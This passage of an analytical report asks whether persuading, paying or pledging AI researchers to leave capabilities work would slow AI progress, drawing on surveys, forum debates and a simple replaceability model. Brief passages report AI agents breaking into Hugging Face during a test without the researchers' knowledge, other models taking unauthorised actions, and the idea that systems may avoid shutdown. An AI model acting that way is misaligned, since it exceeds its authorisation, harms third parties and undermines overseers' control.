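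Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, took a more systematic approach by interviewing 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2021. In each interview, Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them down. The researchers were divided on both. Some expected ordinary development to solve the problem or thought testing would catch faults before release. Others pointed out that humans have conflicting goals too.

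Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything during the conversation, and 24 said yes. Five or six months later, Gates contacted the participants again, and 95% replied. Just over half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

These results suggest that a long, private conversation can influence researchers, though they probably overstate the effect. Participants reported their own changes to the person who had interviewed them, and Gates had no comparison group. Gates also tended not to ask people about changing their minds if they seemed frustrated. The 15% is about 14 people, and a new action at work could be anything from reading a paper to starting a different project.

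The answers about future work support the 2012 objection. Of 55 researchers who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Those who were not interested often said they had other skills and priorities, or that the problem was not theirs to solve. Many researchers assumed governments, companies or society would deal with it.

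The interviews took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when 22% of participants thought people would never build AGI. Some of these views were not very firm. Of 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine gave an estimated date for it elsewhere in the same conversation.

### Written arguments

Later in 2022, Gates and Burns asked 28 randomly selected researchers who had published machine learning papers to rate introductions to AI safety (*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*). They scored each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was. They preferred a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which were popular with people already concerned about AI risk, did worst. Participants complained that some of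 the material was philosophical or speculative, and wanted empirical evidence and authors who worked in AI.

Several people who read the results pointed out that someone can like an essay without changing their mind. Steinhardt's posts barely mentioned alignment and made no explicit claim about human extinction, so a sceptic could agree with them and carry on as before. One reader wanted to repeat the study with the authors' names swapped, to see how much the ratings depended on status.

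They also disagreed about what to do with such results. One suggested starting with uncontroversial material that might lead researchers to the more worrying conclusions on their own. Another found this alarming, because advocates might start choosing arguments that persuade and stop asking whether they were true. *Ways to buy time*, a forum post from the same period, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, at length on a related concern. He thought that people who reshaped safety arguments to suit machine learning papers had often produced bad papers and left readers confused about what makes an AI safe. A researcher might then accept an argument that its original supporters would not recognise.

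*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to a proper test of persuasion. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, read a short, randomly assigned text, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings: one by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; an older essay about the dangers of other technologies; and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

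People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They reacted similarly to Aschenbrenner's account and the magazine article. They responded most favourably to Russell's text, which fits Gates and Burns's earlier finding of a preference for AI researchers.

Field's experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 for each text if the groups were equal. Comparing the final ratings of two groups that small would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, which is a lot to expect from less than five minutes of reading. The result is evidence against large, immediate conversions, but it doesn't rule out slower changes like those Gates's participants reported.

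Field also suggested that many researchers are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. About 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. People who knew the term better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of that correlation may exist because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

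The answers also show that agreeing with a general statement of concern can mean little. Before reading anything, 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### How many researchers already accept the risk?

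AI Impacts, a research group, ran the largest surveys of researchers' opinions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers to that wording.

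AI Impacts published its latest survey round in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The median answer to the extinction question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. When the organisers combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

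The median's doubling from 5% to 10% may reflect only a fairly small shift in opinion, because people tend to answer this kind of question with round numbers. AI Impacts also draws a new sample for each round, so some of the difference may come from who chose to take part.

Only about one in ten people replied to the 2024 survey, so those who did may be unusually interested in the subject. Suppose that 51% of the people who replied, but only 30% of those who did not, would put the risk at 10% or more. That would be about 32% of everyone invited, still a large minority. Critics of the 2023 survey made their case in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, while Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrated it because they misunderstood its method. The organisers acknowledge that the 2024 sample probably includes too few researchers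 from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on. Advocates who want to slow capabilities research most need to know what those researchers think.

Self-selection can have a much larger effect at meetings about AI risk. Before the public event at Harvard began, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%. A speaker there was mostly addressing people who already thought the danger was serious.

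Researchers can also accept the risk without wanting slower progress. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI risks deserved higher priority, but disagreed on whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. In Field's survey, 42% wanted people to build AGI "eventually, but not soon" and 7% never wanted it built, while the other half wanted it soon or as fast as possible.

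A more recent poll suggests considerable support for slowing down. The technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Almost 40% thought that companies should slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same poll, reported that more than half favoured either slowing or stopping. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be nine or ten percentage points. Of those polled, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, so many researchers who want a slowdown may see it as a way to get the benefits more safely.

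### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known AI researchers to have changed their minds. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told reporters he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer believed that. He had also come to suspect that digital systems could learn better than brains, partly because identical copies of a model can share what each has learned.

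Bengio wrote in 2023 that he had not paid enough attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. He too emphasised the speed of progress, saying in a TED talk quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that people had expected AI to take decades or centuries, but it might arrive within a few years.

Both men described responding to what AI systems could do. The argument that a superintelligent machine might escape human control was decades old, and Bengio had encountered it well before 2023, but progress in AI made it urgent. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence would be catastrophic if it arrived, and a 5% chance that it will arrive within 20 years, would put the risk of catastrophe over that period at 1%. If, after seeing a new model, they raise the chance of arrival to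 50%, their estimate of the risk rises to 10%, even though their opinion of the argument hasn't changed.

The argument still mattered, because people who expect to control the result can welcome rapid progress. LeCun saw the same systems and knew the same arguments as Hinton and Bengio, yet Field cites him as putting the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero. He expects human-level intelligence to come from a different kind of AI than today's language models, and thinks people will be able to design that AI to be safe.

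The AI Impacts surveys are consistent with this explanation. In them, researchers estimated when machines would have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in 2022. It then fell to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and to 2042 in 2024. Researchers had also heard more warnings by then, but the largest drop in their estimates came in the year when they saw the technology change most.

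Dangerous behaviour by AI systems may also persuade researchers. *Ways to buy time* predicted in 2022 that many would take the risk more seriously if they saw clear demonstrations of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and urged safety researchers to produce them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the pessimists had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until that summer's incidents brought their fears to wide attention. This is a journalist's impression of public debate, and nobody has yet published a survey comparing AI researchers' views before and after the incidents.

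Bengio also changed his work, turning to safety research and in 2025 founding LawZero, a non-profit that aims to develop safer forms of AI. Hinton was 75 when he left Google and had little need for another research post. Both had secure reputations and could find an audience for whatever they did next. A doctoral student who reached the same conclusion would have had far fewer options.

### The 2022 dispute over asking researchers to stop

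In 2022 a LessWrong contributor proposed a campaign to persuade leading AGI researchers to stop. The contributor compared it to Israel's efforts to delay Iran's nuclear programme, which include encouraging Iranian scientists to defect. Israel considers delay worthwhile even though Iran might eventually succeed, and the contributor argued that people who expect AGI to kill everyone should likewise value every extra day before it arrives. The contributor was surprised that people with this view put so little effort into reaching researchers at DeepMind.

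The contributor had tried this kind of argument on a small scale with EleutherAI, a group that released language models for anyone to use. On the group's public chat server, the contributor argued that its research was bringing the danger nearer. In a polite discussion of about an hour, some members admitted that publishing a particular technical improvement had been a mistake, and that they might be too fond of publishing exciting results. EleutherAI later did more alignment research. The contributor thought the conversation had helped but could not be sure, and the group had already mentioned such plans.

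Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that accusing people of hastening the apocalypse would make things worse. He said researchers who felt insulted would reject the argument and later dismiss better versions of it as something they had already heard. Byrnes recommended treating capabilities researchers as future allies and starting from what they already believed. He thought advocates could be more direct with people who already accepted the danger, which would explain why the conversation at EleutherAI had gone well.

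Byrnes argues that a failed attempt at persuasion can make later attempts harder. Suppose a blunt accusation persuades 2 researchers out of 100 and makes another 20 unwilling to listen again. If a better argument would later have persuaded three of those 20, the campaign is one researcher worse off. This calculation changes if little time remains before AGI, because the better argument may come too late. One participant had opposed antagonising the AI industry on the grounds that the leading AI experts all work in it, whereas climate scientists are independent of oil companies. He changed his mind partly because he came to expect AGI around 2030 rather than 2040.

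The contributor agreed that DeepMind and OpenAI would need a different approach from EleutherAI. Others in the discussion again raised the lack of an alternative for researchers who leave. One said that nobody likes simply being told to leave a job, so advocates should have a specific alternative ready. Neither Byrnes nor the contributor had data comparing friendly with confrontational outreach, and the studies by Gates and Field did not compare the two.

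*Ways to buy time* favoured individual conversations between AGI researchers and safety researchers who understood the technical arguments. It argued that a written introduction cannot respond to a reader's objections, and that many researchers at AI companies already knew about the alignment problem but expected existing methods to solve it. It recommended finding flaws in those methods and discussing them with the people who relied on them. Like Byrnes, it warned that badly prepared outreach could lose researchers' respect.

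Another LessWrong proposal was to pay 1,000 respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, and to offer another $100 million for any solution that alignment researchers could not refute. Most participants would presumably fail, and the hope was that this would convince them and their colleagues that the problem was hard.

One critic expected the opposite result, that all 1,000 researchers would find reasons to think they had solved it. Another argued that if someone paid 100 alignment researchers to produce an argument for the danger that capabilities researchers couldn't refute, they would probably fail too, and their failure might convince people that the danger was not real. A third participant gave an example of how hard such questions can be to settle. Russell and his colleagues had proposed making an AI accept being switched off by keeping it uncertain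 about what people want. As this participant understood it, Yudkowsky thought he had refuted the idea, but Russell disagreed. If alignment experts can't agree on whether a proposal has failed, advocates can't expect a newcomer's failure to be conclusive.

### Concern without a change of work

Recent interviews show that concern is common even among researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical than company researchers that automation would lead to explosive progress. The interviewees disagreed about what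 to do, and some thought certain proposed remedies would be worse than the problem.

Experts often assign responsibility to organisations. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 types of risk had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if nothing changed. They gave most of the responsibility for preventing this to AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. A researcher can agree with all these judgements and still wait for an employer or a government to act, as many of Gates's participants did in 2022.

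Some people also keep their concerns private. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that AI executives reassured the press but expressed fear in private. His statement prompted other researchers to speak up. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano had worked on alignment for years, so he already accepted the argument when he gave this public warning.

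Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), a Czech article on the series, reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and that a disproportionate number had worked on safety. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he considered absurdly high.

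Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the danger. He had publicly accepted the argument and concluded that he should stay. Safety research at an AI company gives people like him much of the line of retreat that the reader wanted in 2012. It also gives them a reason to stay at a company where others are making AI more capable.

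## Does moving researchers out of capabilities work slow it down?

A researcher who accepts the case against AI progress can leave AI, move to safety research, or choose a less dangerous topic within AI. A funder who accepts it can stop paying for capabilities research. How much these choices slow AI down depends largely on replaceability, meaning how much of a departing researcher's work someone else would do instead.

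### Changes of topic, guidelines and grants

Researchers sacrifice the most by leaving AI, because they give up skills that took years to acquire. Their departure helps only by delaying *D*, the deadline set by superintelligence. Researchers who move to safety research can also bring forward *S*, the date of a solution, and keep using most of the same skills. However, safety organisations have a limited number of posts and people who can train newcomers.

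Changing topic within AI is easier than leaving the field, which is why contributors to the 2012 brainstorming thread wanted to publish research guidelines. The NeurIPS conference took a much milder step in 2020 by requiring authors to describe the wider effects of their work, including possible harms. An author could comply by adding a paragraph to a finished paper. The organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist the next year.

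Researchers are more likely to follow guidelines when their funding depends on it. After the pause in genetic engineering that Paul Berg helped to organise, the US National Institutes of Health made compliance with its safety rules a condition of its grants. In December 2024, 38 scientists went further in the journal *Science*, asking funders not to support any work towards creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in known life and which might evade immune systems. Some of the scientists had been working towards creating mirror bacteria themselves. But nobody had yet made one, and no industry depended on them.

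AI grantmakers have much less power over their field than in 2012, when university researchers did more of the leading work. Companies now pay for the largest models out of revenue and investors' money. If grantmakers refused to fund capabilities research at universities, they might even speed it up, because some researchers would take jobs at companies with far more computing power.

Persuading a grantmaker that AI is dangerous also does not guarantee that it will stop funding capabilities companies. Open Philanthropy was already worried about AI when it agreed in 2017 to give OpenAI $30 million over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy had decided that influence over OpenAI was more valuable than withholding support from it.

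### Staying inside a company

Many worried researchers at AI companies make a similar judgement about their own jobs. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, thinks some of them are right. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) says that roles in safety research, governance and information security may be among the best jobs for reducing the risk. People in these roles can study the strongest models, use more computing power, and talk directly to those who set company policy. A careful company can also influence its rivals. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on the precautions it would take as its models improved, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later produced similar ones.

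The advisers think that most other jobs at these companies mainly speed up AI. With some exceptions, they recommend against work that mainly speeds up progress towards AI that transforms society. They expect larger training runs to speed up this progress the most, and fine-tuning and applications to have less effect. A good application still brings in money that the company can spend on the next model.

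Staff can also object from within. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. If only worried people resign, the companies lose their internal critics. For example, if 20 of a company's 100 researchers are worried, and half of them leave and are replaced by people who are not, the share of worried researchers falls from 20% to 10%.

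80,000 Hours warns that people who stay may absorb their colleagues' views for social reasons, and that shares which vest over several years make it costly to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to make departing staff promise not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours tells readers to keep reassessing their jobs and to be willing to resign if they conclude the work is harmful. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, is more pessimistic. Its author doubts that one more researcher would substantially improve a company's chances of making AI safe, and points out that a contract might prevent the researcher from taking a useful discovery elsewhere.

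In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) described how good intentions can lead a company to accelerate. Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026 and led a research infrastructure team there. Employees who believe Anthropic is more responsible than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable.

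Zarkesh fully recognised this reasoning as self-serving only after leaving. The letter is one person's account, and Zarkesh does not try to measure how much Anthropic sped up the field. But the letter suggests that people who stay at a company to influence it should decide in advance what would make them leave.

### A simple model of replaceability

People who take capabilities jobs sometimes say that it makes no difference, because the company would otherwise hire someone else. 80,000 Hours considers this a weak argument. The person offered a job is probably better at the work than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that companies are short of talent. Still, a company usually recovers part of what it loses when someone resigns.

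A simple model shows how much this matters. Assume that computing power is fixed and that the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power *k*. If a share *q* of researchers leaves and employers replace a share *r* of the leavers, the new speed, as a fraction of the old one, is

[1 − *q*(1 − *r*)]^*k*.

The exponent *k* is below 1 because researchers share computers, sometimes duplicate each other's work, and tend to try the best ideas first. Suppose *k* is 0.4, 5% of researchers leave, and employers replace half of them. The workforce shrinks by 2.5%, and progress slows to 0.975^0.4, or about 99%, of its previous speed, which is a loss of about four days of progress per year.

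These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the whole field. The next table varies them.

| Researchers who leave | Share of leavers replaced | Exponent *k* | Slowdown | Days of progress lost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Half | 0.4 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 5% | Half | 0.2 | 0.5% | 2 |
| 5% | Half | 0.8 | 2.0% | 7 |
| 5% | None | 0.4 | 2.0% | 7 |
| 20% | Half | 0.4 | 4.1% | 15 |
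| 50% | None | 0.4 | 24% | 88 |

If 5% of researchers leave, the delay is at most a few weeks in a year for any plausible exponent and replacement rate. A large delay would require a large share of the field to leave, or the people who leave to be much more productive than average.

Suppose each of the 5% who leave does as much as five colleagues, and the replacements are only average. The leavers then account for about 21% of all research effort. Progress slows by 8%, or 29 days in a year, which is about eight times the original result. This is the best argument for Wei Dai's emphasis on "the most promising" researchers, but the argument holds only if advocates can identify those researchers.

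But exceptional researchers often have rivals close behind them. If a researcher who leaves would have invented something six months before anyone else, the field gets the invention six months later. Usually no one can know how long the gap would have been.

A day of lost progress also does not delay *D* by exactly a day. 80,000 Hours points out that chip production may keep growing while research slows. Developers could then make up some of the lost time by running existing ideas on more powerful computers, and that faster progress might come when AI is already more dangerous.

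The model supports moving researchers into safety more strongly than merely removing them from capabilities work. In a field with 1,000 capabilities researchers and 50 safety researchers, where *k* is 0.4 for both groups, if ten people switched and nobody replaced them, capabilities progress would slow by 0.4% and safety progress would speed up by 7.6%. Nearly all the benefit would come from the larger safety workforce, unless the newcomers were poor at safety research or their work substantially advanced capabilities. On these numbers, recruiting ten people to safety from physics or mathematics would be almost as useful.

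### Could computing power replace the researchers?

The 0.4 exponent assumes a moderate trade-off between people and computers. A company that can easily replace people with computing power has little to fear from resignations, while one that needs both in fixed proportions could lose much more. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If *L* is the amount of research labour, *C* the amount of computing power and *a* the weight on labour, a common formula for the speed of progress is

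[*aL*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*C*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ is above 1, either input can fairly easily replace the other, but when it is below 1, a shortage of either one holds back the whole project. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*), which matches the simple model if *a* is 0.4.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which means that computing power can replace researchers quite well. When they accounted for experiments on the largest models becoming more expensive as those models grow, the estimate was close to zero, which means that computing power can hardly replace researchers at all.

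If only a few researchers leave, the slowdown is small under any of these estimates. If the workforce shrinks by 2.5%, an elasticity of 2.6 gives a slowdown of about 1%. An elasticity of zero gives a slowdown of 2.5% if people are the scarce input, and none if computers are.

The difference grows when many people leave. If half of all researchers left and nobody replaced them, progress would slow by 22% with an elasticity of 2.6, compared with 24% in the simple model. With an elasticity of zero, it would slow by half if people were the scarce input, but if companies had more researchers than their computers could support, they could lose the surplus without slowing down. Data from four companies are not enough to tell which case is closest to the truth.

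### Grants for former Soviet scientists

The closest historical test of paying scientists to avoid dangerous work came after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Scientists' wages lost most of their value, and Western governments feared that weapons experts would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow to pay these experts for civilian research.

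Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) used a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists to examine whether Western aid worked. About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. This is encouraging, but the survey recorded only what people said they would consider, and few of them would ever have received such an offer. Those who won grants may also have already had better prospects or a more favourable view of the West.

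Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) had a stronger design. Soon after the Soviet collapse, the financier George Soros gave $500 each, a large sum in that economy, to more than 28,000 scientists who had recently published enough articles in leading journals. Ganguli compared scientists just above the publication threshold with those just below it, who should have been similar in other ways. Among these scientists, the grants more than doubled publications and made recipients more likely to stay in science.

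Soros's programme cost about $14 million in grants, very little for an effect of that size. But it selected scientists based on their publications, whether or not they had ever worked on weapons. It therefore shows that a small payment can keep people in research when their other options are poor, but provides little evidence about whether such payments stop them from helping a weapons programme.

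The former Soviet scientists had lost their incomes, and the grants let them continue doing science in their own country. Leading AI researchers, by contrast, are among the best-paid scientists in the world, and an advocate would be asking them to give up work they enjoy. They are also easier to replace, because an AI company can recruit from universities and rivals all over the world, while a government that wanted a nuclear weapon in 1993 had few substitutes for an experienced Soviet designer. The Soviet experience applies best to AI researchers who already want to do safety research and lack only the money.

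### Paying researchers to switch

*Convincing All Capability Researchers*, an April 2022 LessWrong post, proposed paying 1,000 AI researchers $1 million each to work on alignment for three months. The plan was meant to change their minds, but it would also have taken them away from capabilities research for a while.

Several participants thought employers would not let their researchers take part. They said companies would lose many key staff at once, might be unable to meet commitments to customers, and could threaten to dismiss anyone who accepted the offer. One participant expected such threats to backfire, because researchers would wonder why managers were so afraid of three months of safety work. Another wanted to offer the companies a partnership, and worried that treating their leaders as adversaries would make later cooperation much harder. Someone else suggested buying an AI company.

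Another suggestion was to spread the leave over two years, with an eighth of the researchers away at any time, so each group could build on the last group's work. The simple model can be applied by assuming that the 1,000 researchers provided a fifth of the field's research effort and that nobody replaced them. The field would then lose about eight days of progress if they were all away at once, and about seven if their leave were staggered. With $1 billion in payments, each day of delay would cost more than $125 million. Companies could also plan around staggered absences much more easily.

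The proposal would cost more today. Its supporters assumed in 2022 that all but about 20 highly paid researchers would accept $1 million. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A $1 million offer is least likely to persuade the researchers whose absence would slow a company most.

Smaller versions look more sensible. One participant wanted to start with the 50 most influential researchers, and another with one to five, at $500,000 each. A pilot could show who accepted, whether they changed their minds, and what they did afterwards. The last matters most for slowing progress, because a researcher who returns to the same job after three months has delayed it only briefly. According to the original post, a highly publicised offer might also intensify the race by showing more people how valuable AGI could be.

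### A pledge to stop together

A single researcher who stops work gives up a great deal and barely slows the field. In May 2026 a LessWrong contributor proposed a conditional pledge in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*. Each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every leading company made the same promise. Signatories could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research.

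The contributor had in mind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but left *N* and *K* open. A secure website would check that people worked where they claimed and keep their names secret until enough had signed. Meanwhile, it would show the number of pledges from each company, with the companies' names hidden, so that researchers could see how close the pledge was to taking effect and prepare.

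The first step would be a survey asking employees whether they would accept any version of the pledge. The contributor thought this would be useful whatever the result. If many researchers pledged, the public would see that they were willing to make sacrifices to slow down, which is better evidence of concern than signing an open letter. If few pledged, governments would have a reason to doubt that the industry could restrain itself.

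The pledge faces serious practical obstacles. Every method of checking a work email address carries some risk, and an employer who discovered the pledge could fire those who had signed. Fired researchers in the United States on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers at Chinese companies might attract their government's attention. The contributor could not run the project and offered it to anyone who could.

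Requiring *N* people from every company keeps those who sign from helping a rival, but it also gives each company's staff a veto. If each of the seven companies had an independent 80% chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all seven would reach it would be only 21%. In reality the chances would be correlated, since the same events would influence staff everywhere. Leaving out the companies least likely to join would make a pause more likely but less useful. One commenter estimated that the weaker companies were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause that excluded them would give them time to catch up.

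If the pledge succeeded and 30% of researchers stopped for six months without being replaced, the simple model gives a delay of about 24 days. A sudden strike might cause a longer delay, because teams would lose several people with essential knowledge at once. Even so, the contributor's hopes for influencing governments seem better founded than the hope of gaining much time directly.

Researchers have so far preferred collective action that requires less sacrifice. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about the pace of AI research. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a coordinated slowdown. They did not promise to stop working if the government did not provide that support.

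### Recent resignations

Individual researchers have continued to resign. The best-known is Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before he would have received any of his shares there, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. His statement had more than 115 million views within days.

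Coxon also challenged the argument from replaceability by asking other researchers not to carry on simply because the technology was "happening anyway" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He suggested that they use the moment to call for different conditions, which they could do without resigning.

Two senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what he said, and neither announced that he was leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

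Many of those who resign in protest work on safety. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers responsible for safeguards at leading companies had left within a single week that February. In October David Robinson, a former safety employee at OpenAI, explained his resignation in The Atlantic. He wanted AI companies to adopt the kind of precautions used in nuclear power and aviation, according to BusinessToday's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. When safety staff leave, capabilities research keeps the same number of people, and *S* may come later unless those who left continue their work elsewhere. Coxon and Zarkesh are better examples of what Wei Dai had in mind, since their work helped make AI more capable.

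Nobody appears to have measured how much any of these resignations slowed a company. In the simple model, if one average researcher out of 2,000 leaves and the company finds no replacement, it loses less than two hours of progress in a year. Nolan reports that OpenAI said it had begun training a model much more powerful than its best public one on 28 August, during a summer of protest by employees.

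Resignations might have larger effects through public opinion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) found in *AISN #81* that attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, but the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in the same few days, so the surge cannot all be attributed to him. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training after their models took unauthorised actions during tests. Nolan attributed the pauses partly to growing concern among employees, most of whom had stayed.

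Zarkesh also reported that by late November, Anthropic had delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work, but did not say how many. Such a change would matter far more than a few departures. In the simple model, a company that moved 10% of its capabilities researchers and chose not to replace them would slow its progress by about 4%. Managers can leave the old posts empty, whereas a researcher who resigns has no say in who comes next. The rest of the field would slow less, because rival companies keep their staff and may gain customers.

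### AI systems that do AI research

All these approaches assume that companies need human researchers to make progress. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February.

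Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model. The company also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and humans still supervised that work. Neither figure measures how much of the progress is due to Claude. A large amount of code can add little to progress, and a researcher who asks the right question may contribute more than a model that writes thousands of lines of code to answer it.

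If AI systems can do the same work as people, each resignation matters less. Suppose they supply half of all research effort. Shrinking the human workforce by 2.5%, as in the original example, would then reduce total effort by only 1.25% and set progress back by about two days over a year. If employers could also use AI to replace 90% of the people who left, the delay would be less than half a day. A company could keep its AI systems working during a strike too, which would weaken the conditional pledge.

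Automation could instead increase the effect of departures for a while. If AI systems take over programming and routine experiments but still cannot choose good research directions, the people who choose them may limit how fast the rest of the work goes. A few departures could then cause longer delays than they would have in 2012. Anthropic's figures fit both possibilities, since Claude could lead a quarter of the work either because it can do every kind of task fairly well or because it can do a quarter of the tasks very well.

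Advocates who expect the first possibility have a reason to hurry. 80,000 Hours tells employees of leading AI companies that their influence "may disappear soon". The contributor who proposed the conditional pledge agreed that researchers' chance to have a major effect might be ending, but thought that companies still needed them and that a walkout in 2026 would slow progress.

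## What would hiring researchers to work in secret achieve?

Wei Dai intended secret hiring for extremely promising researchers who accepted the case against AI progress but did not want to abandon their life's work. An employer would pay them to continue the same research and would keep the results secret. Because they accepted the argument, they would know why the employer wanted secrecy.

That makes his plan different from hiring people under a false pretext. In *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, one participant listed ways to sabotage a project that are legal but break ethical norms, including hiring away its best researchers. A recruiter might do this by offering well-paid work on a product that the employer did not intend to build. Researchers who discovered the deception would have little reason to keep the employer's secrets after they left. Another participant pointed out that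 even very good universities and laboratories struggle to hire the best people.

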